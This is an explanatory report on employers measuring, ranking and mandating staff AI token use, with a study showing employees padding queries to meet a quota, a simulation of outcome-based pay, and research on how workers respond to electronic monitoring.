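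That finding weakens the case for ranking people by total use. A list of the top 250 out of 85,000 employees also does little to encourage someone who has never opened the tool, and a company could achieve more by privately reminding people who haven't started. Any benefit from the ranking is also temporary, because a developer needs persuading to try AI only once, while the incentive to climb the ranking remains. Ankit Jain, the founder of The Hangar, told LeadDev that the mistake was "letting an onboarding metric be used for performance-management".

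Executives who praise heavy use often have a commercial interest in it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI models run on. Amazon and Microsoft both sell AI tools and invest heavily in AI companies.

### DORA's case against individual scores

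Conaway concluded in June 2026 that the drawbacks of token leaderboards largely outweigh the benefits. Developers run agents on nonsense projects to stay above the company average, and people who want to produce as much as possible may accept poor AI code without careful review. Conaway also cites a claim that teams with the highest budgets often get only slightly more throughput for ten times the cost.

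Rankings may also make employees feel stressed and insecure if they think that low token counts could hurt their reviews or lead the company to replace them. Conaway also mentions reports of developers who kept their best prompts and methods to themselves so that colleagues could not overtake them. The strongest argument for rankings is that they help a company find its best users so that others can learn from them, but a user who shares a good method risks losing their place.

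Most of this evidence comes from outside DORA's research. The reports of hoarding come from a podcast, and the claim about diminishing returns comes from a blog post. Conaway cites Gergely's article for the reports of job insecurity and of people spending just above the average, so they don't independently confirm what the Microsoft and Salesforce engineers said. Conaway makes a plausible case that these things happen, but nobody has measured how often.

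Conaway advises companies to stop comparing individuals, because "company-wide aggregates are meaningless, and individual scores are harmful". Companies could instead measure token use by team, application or type of work, and compare it with results such as cost per accepted change and how much code has to be rewritten. Starburst, a data company, judges its AI use by standard delivery measures and the time it takes to resolve incidents.

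Conaway doesn't consistently apply the view that individual scores are harmful. The same article praises Shopify, where everyone's spending is visible by name, and a company can't choose its heaviest users as mentors without looking at individual figures. DORA's objection makes more sense as an objection to scores that colleagues or bosses use to compare people.

Many companies still count tokens despite these doubts. In LeadDev's 2026 survey, 58 percent of respondents said their organisation measured the impact of AI by token use. But 57 percent called this ineffective at showing real value, and only 19 percent rated tokenmaxxing as effective. Manu Narayan, the chief information officer at GitLab, told LeadDev that it's very hard to know whether someone is gaming the ranking. A person may send a lot of context to climb it or because the task needs it.

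### Reviews, promotions and dismissals

Several employers have gone beyond rankings and made AI use affect employees' careers. Most of the examples below come from Burleigh (2026), *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*, and the Coinbase case comes from its chief executive's own account.

| Employer | When | What the employer considers | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | 2025 | Whether engineers had started using Copilot or Cursor by a deadline | Job |
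| Ring and related Amazon businesses | 2025 | A written explanation of how the applicant uses AI | Promotion |
| KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm | Announced 2025, applies to 2026 reviews | How well staff have met the firm's AI goals | Annual review |
| Accenture, a consulting firm | February 2026 | Weekly log-ins to AI tools by some senior staff | Promotion to leadership roles |
| Meta | 2026 | "AI-driven impact" | Annual review |

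The harshest case is Coinbase, which its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described on a podcast in August 2025. The company had bought Copilot and Cursor, and colleagues told Armstrong that it could take quarters to get all the engineers started. He gave them until the end of the week instead and called a Saturday meeting with everyone who had missed the deadline. Some had a good reason, such as just having returned from a trip, and some who did not "got fired". Armstrong did not say how many, and the company did not immediately comment to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Engineers only had to start using the tools, not use them every day, so Coinbase would not have needed a token ranking to enforce the rule.

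The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), a report from the Financial Times, quotes an internal email telling associate directors and senior managers that regular use of the firm's main AI tools would be a "visible input to talent discussions" about that summer's leadership promotions. The rule didn't apply to staff in 12 European countries, the division that serves the US federal government, or some joint ventures. Accenture defended the rule by saying that its strategy requires people to adopt the latest tools to serve clients well.

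A log-in count is about the weakest measure of AI use an employer could choose, because a manager who opens the tool every Monday and closes it again is counted the same as one who works with it all week. Two people told the newspaper that the tools were not very useful and that some were "broken slop generators". One of them said they would quit if the policy applied to them, which it did not. Most staff at Accenture and KPMG are consultants, accountants and the like, but the same kind of rule would be easy to apply to software engineers, whose records are usually more detailed.

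Engineers can't pad a written account, like the one Ring asks for, by leaving an agent running, though this approach probably favours people who write well about themselves. Ring's managers also had to show how AI helped them do "more with less" without adding staff. Ring's requirements fit poorly with Amazon's June 2026 statement that it does not require teams to use AI tools or track individual usage as a performance metric. The statement may be literally true, since Ring asks for an explanation rather than a count, but it would be hard to convince a Ring engineer who wants a promotion that AI use is optional.

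Meta's rule was also about results. Employees had to show that they had used AI to succeed in their jobs and had built tools that improved productivity. In January 2026, Meta overhauled its review system so that the highest performers could earn bonuses of more than 200 percent. The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing* attributes the token race on Claudeonomics to the AI requirement. That is plausible, because impact is hard to show and everyone could see token counts, but no employee in these accounts gives the requirement as their reason.

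### What changed when the bills rose

By the spring of 2026, companies that had pushed people to use more AI were worrying about the cost. Uber had encouraged adoption with leaderboards that ranked teams, and its chief technology officer said in April that the company had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Fortune (2026). TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* reports that companies' AI bills have tripled even though the price per token has fallen about 98 percent since late 2022. If both figures describe the same spending, companies were buying about 150 times as many tokens. Much of the increase comes from agents, which use far more tokens on a task than older assistants did.

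Meta reversed course within about two months of the end of Claudeonomics. A June memo to about 6,000 employees warned that internal AI use would cost billions of dollars in 2026, and that individuals and teams could not see or control their usage. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) says the company was building a platform to track workers' usage and spending in real time, set budgets and limits, and send automatic alerts about unusual spikes. The Decoder reports that the budgets start in 2027. Bosworth, who had said of his engineer's token spending "Keep doing it. No limit", wrote in a separate memo that token usage alone "is not a measure of impact of any kind".

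In May, Microsoft cancelled most of the Claude Code licences in one large group and moved engineers to its own Copilot tool. In early August, executive vice president Jay Parikh told staff that "tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for", and the company made a cheaper OpenAI model the default. It also introduced token budgets for its divisions.

Reports disagree about how strict those budgets are. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*, which broke the story, describes limits on what engineers can spend, and TNW calls the budgets caps. LeadDev describes targets for divisions, which could face restrictions. Ynetnews' *$28,000 per employee in 28 days* says Microsoft is not known to have set a hard ceiling for individual engineers. The budgets therefore seem most likely to be division-wide targets, although a manager whose division is over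 budget will presumably look for the biggest spenders.

About 350 Microsoft employees in the United States entered their AI costs in a spreadsheet that staff use to share information about pay and working conditions. The median was about $300 over 28 days, and the highest was about $28,000. These are voluntary reports from a tiny share of the workforce, so they can't show what Microsoft spends, but they suggest that a few people account for much of the cost.

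SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, thinks people have overstated the lessons of Meta and Uber. It attributes their trouble to poor incentives and poor staff allocation that it did not find at other organisations. It says budgets are now normal but range from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. It also describes a new kind of gaming, in which employees shift work to the company's Microsoft 365 Copilot subscription to make their token allowance last longer.

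Engineers who once had to worry about using too little AI may now have to worry about using too much. Meta's new alerts are meant to catch the same kind of spending that made someone a "Token Legend" in April. The companies still collect much the same records.

Employers are still appraising people on AI. Stoller (2026), in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, reported in December that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI but gives no credit for saving time. An employee who finishes a task faster with AI would presumably have to show what else they got done.

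## How much measured AI use is gaming when a quota is set?

Engineers at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce told reporters that people padded their AI use, but outsiders can't tell how much of the total was padding. To estimate that share, researchers need a company that set a quota and kept what people typed. The medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied did both.

### Why a quota invites gaming

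The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The better-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", appears in Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. At JetBrains, where engineers had no target to meet, they made only slightly more commits in weeks when they used far more tokens. If JetBrains set a token quota, engineers could meet it without committing anything, and even that weak link between tokens and commits might disappear.

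*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) helps explain the harm done by padding, which Goodhart's law does not. It shows why paying people for the easily measured part of a job can make the whole job worse. One of its examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

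In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and how tired the worker gets depends only on the total. Suppose the employer pays a rate α for each unit of the measured task and nothing extra for the other. Whenever α is above zero, the worker spends no time on the unmeasured task, because it is just as tiring and earns nothing extra. If the job is worthless without that task, the employer does best to set α to zero and pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

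Real engineers usually care about their product, and their colleagues notice if they neglect it, so the effect should be weaker in practice. The result also depends on the two tasks competing for attention. If doing more of the measured task makes the other one easier, then in the model the company should reward it more. Companies that set AI quotas are in effect relying on this, since they hope that people who use the tool more will learn to work better with it.

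Suppose Hana, an engineer, works an eight-hour day and has 25 useful messages to send to an AI agent. She always sends those 25, and each extra message takes her 4 minutes to think up, send and wait for.

| Daily quota | Filler messages | Time spent on filler | Time left for useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8 hours |
| 30 | 5 | 20 minutes | 7 hours 40 minutes |
| 40 | 15 | 1 hour | 7 hours |
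| 60 | 35 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 5 hours 40 minutes |

With a quota of 40 messages, a usage dashboard would show a 60 percent rise in Hana's AI use, even though her useful work had fallen by an eighth. She could stop sending filler once she reached 40, but a leaderboard or a payment per message would set no such limit. At $2 a message, an hour of filler would earn her $30 and an hour of useful work would earn her nothing beyond her salary, so she would have a reason to send filler all day.

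The table leaves out the benefit a company wants from a quota. A colleague who has never opened the tool might try it because of the quota and find a good use for it. Whether the quota is worthwhile depends on how many employees are like Hana and how many are like this colleague.

### The quota of 200 queries a month

The company, which Gong and colleagues call MedTech Corp to protect its identity, has about 9,000 workers in 46 branches across China. On 1 March 2025 it opened an AI chat assistant to the roughly 5,000 who don't work in production, including sales, research, technical support and administrative staff. The assistant runs on DeepSeek models adapted to MedTech's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes, instead of spending 40 to 60 minutes searching by hand.

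Only 14.8 percent of these employees tried it in the first month. On 31 March, the chief executive's office ordered them all to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the quota would get a formal warning, and anyone who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay, or roughly three hours' wages. An employee who was 100 queries short could make them up in three hours by spending just under two minutes on each, and could do it during paid working hours, so padding would cost the employee less than the fine.

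The quota did get people to use the tool. By the end of April, 46 percent had used it at least once, and by the end of June, 59.1 percent had. The other 41 percent had never sent a query after three months of a compulsory quota, so enforcement was probably uneven.

Gong and colleagues found three signs that many users were filling the quota rather than working with the assistant:

- **Totals.** Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. The 95 percent includes people who fell short of 200, so it mainly shows that very few carried on once they had met the quota.
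- **Timing.** Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries. Each of the last few workdays accounted for 7 to 8 percent.
- **Content.** Of all the queries, 31 percent either repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work.

The totals and the timing could have partly innocent explanations. Someone with 190 useful queries might add ten to avoid a warning, and sales staff may be busier at the end of the month. The content of the queries is better evidence of gaming, although it depends on how the researchers sorted the queries.

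### How the researchers classified the queries

The company's logs held the full text and time of every query. Gong and colleagues counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one that the same employee had already sent that month. They then used an AI model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to sort queries into three groups: clearly related to work, generic or weakly related to work, and personal or off-task. They gave the model the query and the employee's position, branch and department, but not the date, the quota in force or the employee's results, so it could not mark queries more harshly because a branch had the higher quota.

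The researchers classed a question about safety rules for active medical devices, for example, as clearly work-related, a question about why spreadsheet columns don't line up as generic, and requests for a bridegroom's speech and a fourth-grade maths puzzle as off-task. They counted repeated and off-task queries as low quality and everything else as useful. Generic queries made up only about 3 percent of the total, and counting them as low quality too gave similar results.

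Three people also labelled 1,000 randomly chosen queries using the same information. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The model scored 0.815 against the three people's majority view, which is conventionally considered almost perfect agreement. The people agreed with one another slightly more, at 0.872 on a related scale.

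This check shows that the model classified the queries much as people did, but neither set of classifications shows why an employee sent a query. The 31 percent could be too low, because an employee can fill a quota with sensible questions about medical devices without needing the answers, and slightly reworded repeats would not be counted. It could also be too high, because people send chatbots personal questions even without a quota, and someone may repeat a question hoping for a better answer. To find out how much of the low-quality use the quota had caused, the researchers needed to see what happened when the quota changed.

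### What disappeared when the company halved the quota

In July 2025, after branches complained that the quota took too much time, headquarters cut it from 200 to 100 without first looking at the usage figures or the queries. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and branches interpreted the memo differently. Nineteen switched in July, eight more switched between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota at the end of the year. The researchers left out four very small branches.

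This muddle let them compare people at the same company who had different quotas in the same month. They measured how each person changed after their branch switched, and adjusted for the change among people in branches that had not switched. He and colleagues used a similar method at the company with the doubling mandate.

| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower quota |
|---|---|
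| All queries | About 29 fewer, or 30 percent of the average |
| Repeated or off-task queries | About 26 fewer |
| Useful queries | About 3 fewer, not statistically significant |
| Sales, for sales staff only | 7 percent higher |

Repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90 percent of the drop in queries. In an alternative model that estimates proportional changes, these queries fell by about two thirds. Since they made up 31 percent of all queries under the old quota, roughly a fifth of the company's measured AI use seems to have existed only because the quota was 200 rather than 100. Some of the remaining low-quality queries must have been filler for the new quota, because 18 percent of queries were still repeated or off-task and 11 percent of users now sent exactly 100.

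The finding about useful queries is less firm than the table makes it look. The uncertainty range runs from 14 fewer useful queries a month to 7 more. When the researchers let each branch follow its own trend, the estimated loss grew to about 9, which was close to statistically significant.

The average also combines opposite changes in useful queries. People who had sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota cut about 59 queries a month, around 20 of which the researchers had classed as useful. Everyone else sent about as many queries as before, but with 13 fewer low-quality ones and 14 more useful ones. The 20 lost queries may have been real work that the old quota had prompted, or filler that looked like work and was misclassified. Managers cut about 44 queries a month, compared with 26 for other staff.

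### How far to trust the comparison, and the sales figure

The comparison assumes that without the lower quota, people in the branches that switched would have followed the same trend as people in the others. Gong and colleagues found that the branches were similar in size, staff and earlier AI use, and that their use followed similar trends before the switch. When they shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times, the false effects clustered around zero. In branches that had not switched, many people kept sending about 200 queries, so news of the lower quota had apparently not changed their behaviour.

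These checks don't rule out every other explanation. Local human resources staff decided whether to act on the memo, so a branch might have acted on it just after getting a better manager, who also improved sales.

This matters most for the 7 percent rise in sales, which comes from just over 500 sales staff in eight branches. The uncertainty range is about 1 to 14 percent, and dropping any one branch made little difference. The rise is also surprisingly large for such a small change in behaviour. Sales staff sent about 28 fewer low-quality queries a month, which would save them less than an hour at two minutes each. In the study, each extra low-quality query was associated with about 0.025 percent lower sales, so 28 fewer would correspond to a gain of only 0.7 percent, a tenth of the estimate. Gong and colleagues suggest that the lower quota may also have spared staff a rush at the end of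 the month and moved their remaining AI use towards their work, but they can't separate these explanations. The evidence that the lower quota did not hurt sales is stronger than the evidence that it raised them by 7 percent.

The study also can't show whether the original quota was better than no quota, because every branch started on the same day and there were none without a quota to compare with. The researchers don't claim to know the best quota either, since one that is too low may not get hesitant people started.

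### Would engineers do the same?

Some of the 5,000 employees did technical work. One of the study's example queries is a request for a C program to control a buzzer. But Gong and colleagues broke down their results by earlier use, seniority, experience and gender, not by job, and they measured output only for sales staff. Nobody has published a comparable study of software engineers under a quota.

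The closest evidence is the JetBrains data, which come from engineers who used agents voluntarily. Agarwal and colleagues call the reports of engineers inflating their usage anecdotal and note that their own estimates don't predict the effects of an imposed target. There are reasons to expect engineers to respond to a target differently from the staff at MedTech.

Padding takes an engineer less time than it took MedTech employees, and it costs the employer more money. MedTech employees had to type or paste every query by hand, but an engineer can give an agent a pointless job and do real work while it runs. In Hana's case, the lost hour might shrink to five minutes while the bill went up. A company with a token quota should therefore expect the waste to show up more in its spending than in lost working time.

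Padding by engineers is also harder to recognise. A request for a bridegroom's speech at MedTech was clearly unrelated to work, but an engineer may have good reasons to build a prototype and throw it away. When JetBrains asked staff what kind of value their week's tasks with AI had created, 59 percent chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Someone who sorted engineers' sessions the way Gong and colleagues sorted the queries could easily count some of these experiments as gaming.

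A quota may also bring in fewer new users among engineers. MedTech started with 14.8 percent of staff using the tool, so a push could bring in many newcomers. In the JetBrains survey, only 3 percent of respondents had not used a company-paid AI tool that week, even without a mandate. JetBrains makes AI tools, so its staff are unusually likely to use them. Still, if nearly all of a company's engineers already use AI, a quota would lead to padded usage and few new users.

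AT&T has also introduced a cap on AI use, according to Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026). A cap removes the reason to pad usage, but it also makes some useful work harder and doesn't help an employer measure what the AI accomplished.

### Rewarding finished work instead of tokens

An employer could instead reward the work that people complete with AI. In October 2026, Xu, Liu and colleagues simulated this in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*. AI models played the employees, and each supervised another AI model, the agent, that tried to fix bugs in code from real software projects. The researchers told some simulated employees to keep the conversation going and use as many tokens as possible, and told others to get a correct result at the lowest cost and then stop. They used tests that neither model could see to check whether each bug was fixed.

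| | Told to use many tokens | Told to get a correct result cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Hard bugs fixed | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Average tokens per bug | 21,100 | 9,400 |

The token-saving employee fixed almost as many bugs as the token-maximising one with less than half the tokens, but did worse on the hard bugs, of which there were only five. Two cases show why. In one, the agent's first fix was correct. The token-saving employee accepted it after 7,696 tokens, while the token-maximising employee asked for more tests and documentation and used 33,602. In the other, the first fix was wrong. The token-maximising employee asked whether existing programs would still work, which led the agent to correct it, while the token-saving employee said the fix looked good and stopped.

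Xu and colleagues score outcomes by dividing the number of verified fixes by the cost of computing. This score can discourage worthwhile work. Suppose a team fixes 50 bugs for $100, a score of 0.5, and could fix 5 more by spending another $20 on checking. Doing so would lower its score to about 0.46 (55/120), even if each extra fix were worth $500 to the company. More checking raises the score only when it produces more fixes per dollar than the team's average, which is least likely on hard bugs. An employer could avoid this by subtracting the cost from the value of the fixes, but someone would have to put a value on each fix.

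The researchers also tested a payment scheme in which the employee earns a share of the value of each correct fix and pays a fine for approving a bad one. They set the fine at the damage divided by the chance of being caught, so if a defect costs the company $500 and checks catch one in five, the fine would be $2,500. In their calculation, an employee who submitted everything would deliver about 38 correct and 61 defective fixes a week, compared with about 19 correct and 3 defective under the scheme. The scheme would therefore prevent most of the defects but also hold back half of the correct fixes. These figures depend on assumed wages, bug values and checking accuracy, and a company would have difficulty imposing such fines on real engineers.

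The simulated employees padded because the researchers told them to, so the simulation can show what follows if people pad, but not whether a reward would make them do it. When Xu and colleagues removed those instructions and described only the reward, both kinds of employee fixed 37.5 percent of the bugs and used nearly the same number of tokens. The estimated gain in efficiency was 4.5 percent, with a range of uncertainty from a 32 percent loss to a 62 percent gain. The MedTech study is much better evidence that people pad in response to a quota.

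Paying for verified fixes also wouldn't solve the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. The tests in the simulation checked whether a fix worked, not whether colleagues could understand the code a year later. An engineer paid by the fix would have less reason to write clear code, review other people's changes or take on a bug that might need three days.

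## How do workers respond to electronic monitoring?

When an employer counts what people do, they may pad their work, but they may also work harder, feel more stressed, hide their methods or stop caring about the rules. Researchers have studied these reactions since the 1980s, usually under the name electronic performance monitoring, which means using technology to observe, record and analyse people's work. The term covers monitoring for coaching as well as for ranking or discipline. Most participants in these studies were call-centre staff, office workers or students doing short tasks in a laboratory, so the findings may not fully apply to software engineers.

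### The average effects

Two research teams have published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combines 70 samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combines 73 samples with a total of 17,512 people. Ravid's team published a later version in 2023, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, so the 2020 figures are not final. The two teams searched much the same literature, so their samples probably overlap.

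Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The last column of the table gives the figures from Siegel and colleagues in plain terms, assuming that employers monitor half of the workers.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 version | The typical monitored worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.19 | Is more stressed than about 59 percent of unmonitored workers |
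| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.02, not significant | Is less satisfied than about 58 percent of them |
| Performance | −0.01, not significant | 0.05, not significant | Performs about the same |
| Rule-breaking | 0.09 | No figure | Breaks more rules than about 57 percent of them |

These effects are small, though Siegel and colleagues point out that many people are monitored for several hours a day over many years. The effects also vary a lot between studies. If the true effect on stress follows a bell curve across studies, monitoring is associated with no extra stress, or with less, in roughly a quarter of them. The largest effect in the 2020 version concerned privacy. The typical monitored worker felt more intruded upon than about three quarters of unmonitored workers, although only four samples measured this.

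Neither Ravid and colleagues nor Siegel and colleagues found a reliable gain in overall performance, but Ravid's team found a small gain (0.11) in performance on core job tasks. That gain was largest (0.20) when employers monitored for safety or record-keeping, for example with cameras worn by police officers. Siegel's team excluded studies that monitored whether hospital staff cleaned their hands, because that is a single, well-defined behaviour. If Ravid's team included more studies of this kind, that could explain part of the difference between their results. Monitoring may work better when the employer wants one specific action than when the job has many parts, as an engineer's does.

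Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.16 in workplaces and zero in laboratories. In one laboratory study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Nobody's pay or career depended on the result, so the students probably felt little strain. The workplace studies cover real jobs, but nearly all of them compare people who happened to be monitored more with people who happened to be monitored less. Simple, repetitive work with little freedom is the easiest to monitor, and it may be stressful anyway.

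Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a much stronger link with low satisfaction (−0.31) and stress (0.27) when the system gave people feedback, which seems to count against coaching. But the comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of having a real job, because all the studies without feedback took place in laboratories and all but one of those with feedback took place in workplaces. It also includes only two samples with feedback for satisfaction and four for stress. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the feedback may also have been dull, such as a count of the work someone had already done. A dashboard that tells an engineer she sent 40 messages yesterday gives similar feedback.

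In an older, more favourable meta-analysis, Carroll (2006) concluded that more electronic monitoring goes with better performance. Carroll looked specifically at monitoring as a way of giving feedback. Feedback improves performance on average, with or without a computer, so the gain may have come from the feedback.

Newer reviews cover software that takes over parts of a manager's job, such as allocating tasks, monitoring and evaluating. In *The algorithmic management paradox*, a review of research from 2015 to January 2026, Lu (2026) asks which kind of freedom these systems affect, arguing that it is too simple to ask whether they empower or control people. An engineer with a usage dashboard may still decide how to solve a problem, while one with a usage mandate can no longer choose whether to use AI for it.

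Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues pooled 73 samples with 24,578 people in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*. People tended to see personnel decisions as less fair, and to trust them less, when an algorithm was involved. The study covers decisions rather than monitoring itself, but it is relevant to employers that use an AI model to grade engineers' sessions.

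### Working behind a curtain

In 2009, a researcher tested the effect of limiting what managers could see at a large factory in China that made mobile phones and data cards. The production lines had been laid out so that managers could see everything. The researcher first placed undergraduates on the lines as workers, and they discovered that the operators had found faster ways of working but hid them whenever a manager came near. Operators said it was easier to keep quiet because management would ask for data to prove that a new method was better, and they had none. They also had no financial reason to work faster, because the factory paid them a flat rate per shift.

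The researcher had planned to make the lines even more visible, but tried curtains instead after one operator said they could be much more productive with curtains all around the line. Two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night team, worked inside curtains for five months. Their output rose from about 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while the 28 other teams stayed at about 218. The gain was roughly 11 percent, or about 7 percent in stricter estimates that account for lasting differences between lines.

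Output behind the curtains is unlikely to have risen because workers knew that researchers were studying them, though people sometimes do work harder for that reason. The night teams' output rose too, and they thought the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. But only four teams worked behind curtains, which is a small number for such a broad conclusion.

The curtain hid how people worked, but the factory still counted each line's output and defects every hour, and the operators on a line could still see each other. A software company could similarly look at what a team delivers without reading its prompts. Engineers might then feel freer to try an odd way of using an agent, but the employer would take a bigger risk than the factory did. A shortcut that damaged a data card would soon show up in the defect count, whereas a shortcut in code might cause trouble a year later.

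### Monitoring and rule-breaking

Employers often monitor people to stop them breaking rules, but monitoring is positively correlated with rule-breaking. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies of why this might happen. In the first, a survey of more than 100 employees in the United States, monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. However, employers may install monitoring because their staff already behave badly.

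To test the cause, the researchers gave another 200 employees tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Everyone had a chance to cheat, and those who believed they were being watched cheated more. They were also more likely to say that whoever was in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues think monitoring makes people feel less responsible for what they do, and so more willing to act against their own standards.

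Fair treatment weakened the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator spoke to participants and whether participants received the cash they had been promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less. The experiment was brief, though, and nobody risked a job by cheating. Monitoring can deter misconduct when it targets one specific act and leads to a quick response, and Thiel and colleagues acknowledge this in the case of theft by restaurant workers. The average from Siegel and colleagues includes earlier work by Thiel's team, so the two findings are not fully independent.

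An engineer who pads a token count might similarly reason that the company is responsible for the waste because the leaderboard was its idea. Neither study tested this, and the engineers who spoke to journalists about padding mostly described a simpler motive, the wish to avoid looking like a light user.

### Posting drivers' scores

A company that already collects individual data has to decide whether to show people how they compare with their colleagues. Blader, Gartenberg and Prat (2015), in *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices*, tested the effect of such comparisons at a US transport company that was installing electronic recorders in its trucks. The recorders compared each driver's performance, including fuel use and idling time, with a benchmark for the route.

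The researchers randomly assigned the company's sites to three conditions. At some sites, drivers saw only their own results. At others, the company also posted everyone's scores, either by name or by employee number to keep drivers anonymous. According to an early draft by Blader and colleagues, the company had about 10,000 drivers at about 300 sites and posted the scores weekly. Drivers earned an hourly wage and no bonus based on the scores.

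The company was also several years into changing its culture from individual effort to teamwork. Some sites had started the programme and others had not, and the drivers' pay and formal procedures were the same at both. The results went in opposite directions:

- At sites that had not started the programme, posting scores improved fuel efficiency by 4.5 percent compared with sites where drivers saw only their own.
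- At sites that had started it, posting scores reduced fuel efficiency by 10.7 percent.

These figures come from a working paper, and the estimates changed between drafts. *Performance management and workplace culture*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights of the version published in 2019, puts the gap between the two kinds of site at 15 to 27 percent of a standard deviation in driving efficiency. That is modest compared with the ordinary differences between drivers.

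Only the postings with names had an effect. Drivers who saw the same scores beside employee numbers learned just as much about their own position, so the researchers attribute the effect to competition between people who can identify each other. At the teamwork sites, the best quarter of drivers reduced their effort. Blader and colleagues think they did so to avoid embarrassing less successful teammates. When managers saw the results, they stopped the postings immediately.

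The researchers did not randomly assign sites to the teamwork programme, so the sites could have differed in other ways. To check, they compared similar sites and, separately, replaced the programme with a survey measure of how strongly employees felt part of a team. The pattern held in both cases, but not when they used a measure of satisfaction with pay and benefits instead.

A company that ignored its own culture could have missed these opposite effects. About 35 percent of the sites had started the programme at the time. If all the sites were the same size, a loss of 10.7 percent at those sites and a gain of 4.5 percent at the others would give an average loss of less than 1 percent. Some of the near-zero averages in the meta-analyses could hide opposite effects in the same way.

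Learning their rank can also affect how workers perform. At a US trucking company, drivers' fuel efficiency rose after they learned they ranked higher and fell after they learned they ranked lower, mainly among drivers near the top and bottom. A ranking may therefore discourage the drivers a company most wants to improve.

Many software teams resemble the teamwork sites more than the others, since engineers review each other's code and often share responsibility for the same system. A named leaderboard might therefore harm them more than it would harm truck drivers who work alone. The drivers were also ranked on fuel efficiency, which the company wants, whereas an engineer may top a token ranking just by spending more money.

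### Where monitoring has helped

Some studies have linked monitoring to better work. *The Invisible Eye?* followed call-centre employees over time and found that the quality of their calls was higher when assessments were closer together. This is some of the more useful evidence in favour of monitoring because it concerns quality in a real job, but it doesn't prove that more frequent assessments caused the improvement.

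Skilled professionals can respond well to monitoring too. Siegel and colleagues cite a field experiment in which airline captains used less fuel, especially when they had a specific target to meet. Captains are highly trained and make many of their own decisions, so they are a better comparison for engineers than students putting pegs in a box.

Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, surveyed 223 employees in China at two points in time. Employees who experienced more monitoring performed better, whether the monitoring was meant to develop them or to prevent misconduct. Their confidence in their own ability accounted for part of this link. Monitoring could give people confidence by showing them that they are doing well, but people who are already confident may also be more comfortable with monitoring.

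Supporters of monitoring also argue that it makes appraisals fairer. An employer with good records can rely less on a manager's impressions, which can favour people who talk confidently about their work. Suppose two engineers build a feature together and the louder one presents it. The repository shows who wrote which parts and who fixed the bugs afterwards, so the quieter engineer can get credit for that work. Records of AI use would help much less, because they show who ran the agent and for how long, but not who decided what it should build.

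### Does it matter what the monitoring is for?

Ravid and colleagues compared monitoring with different stated purposes. Workers monitored for appraisal or loss prevention had worse attitudes to their job and employer than unmonitored workers (a correlation of −0.20). Workers monitored for development, the purpose closest to coaching, had better attitudes (a correlation of 0.20), but this result comes from only three samples and is so uncertain that the true effect could be negative.

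Research on coaching is even scarcer for stress and performance. None of the development studies in the 2020 version measured stress, and only two measured performance, too few to analyse. Siegel and colleagues also had just two samples on development and performance, and found a correlation of zero, with a range of uncertainty from −0.17 to 0.17. An employer can therefore reasonably hope that people will dislike monitoring less if it is for their benefit, but has little evidence that they will be less stressed or do better work.

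Wells, Moorman and Werner (2007), in *The impact of the perceived purpose of electronic performance monitoring*, studied how the purpose employees see in monitoring relates to how fairly treated, satisfied and committed they feel, and whether they feel they owe the employer something in return. Siegel and colleagues list this study among those in which monitoring had better effects when employers used it to develop and support people.

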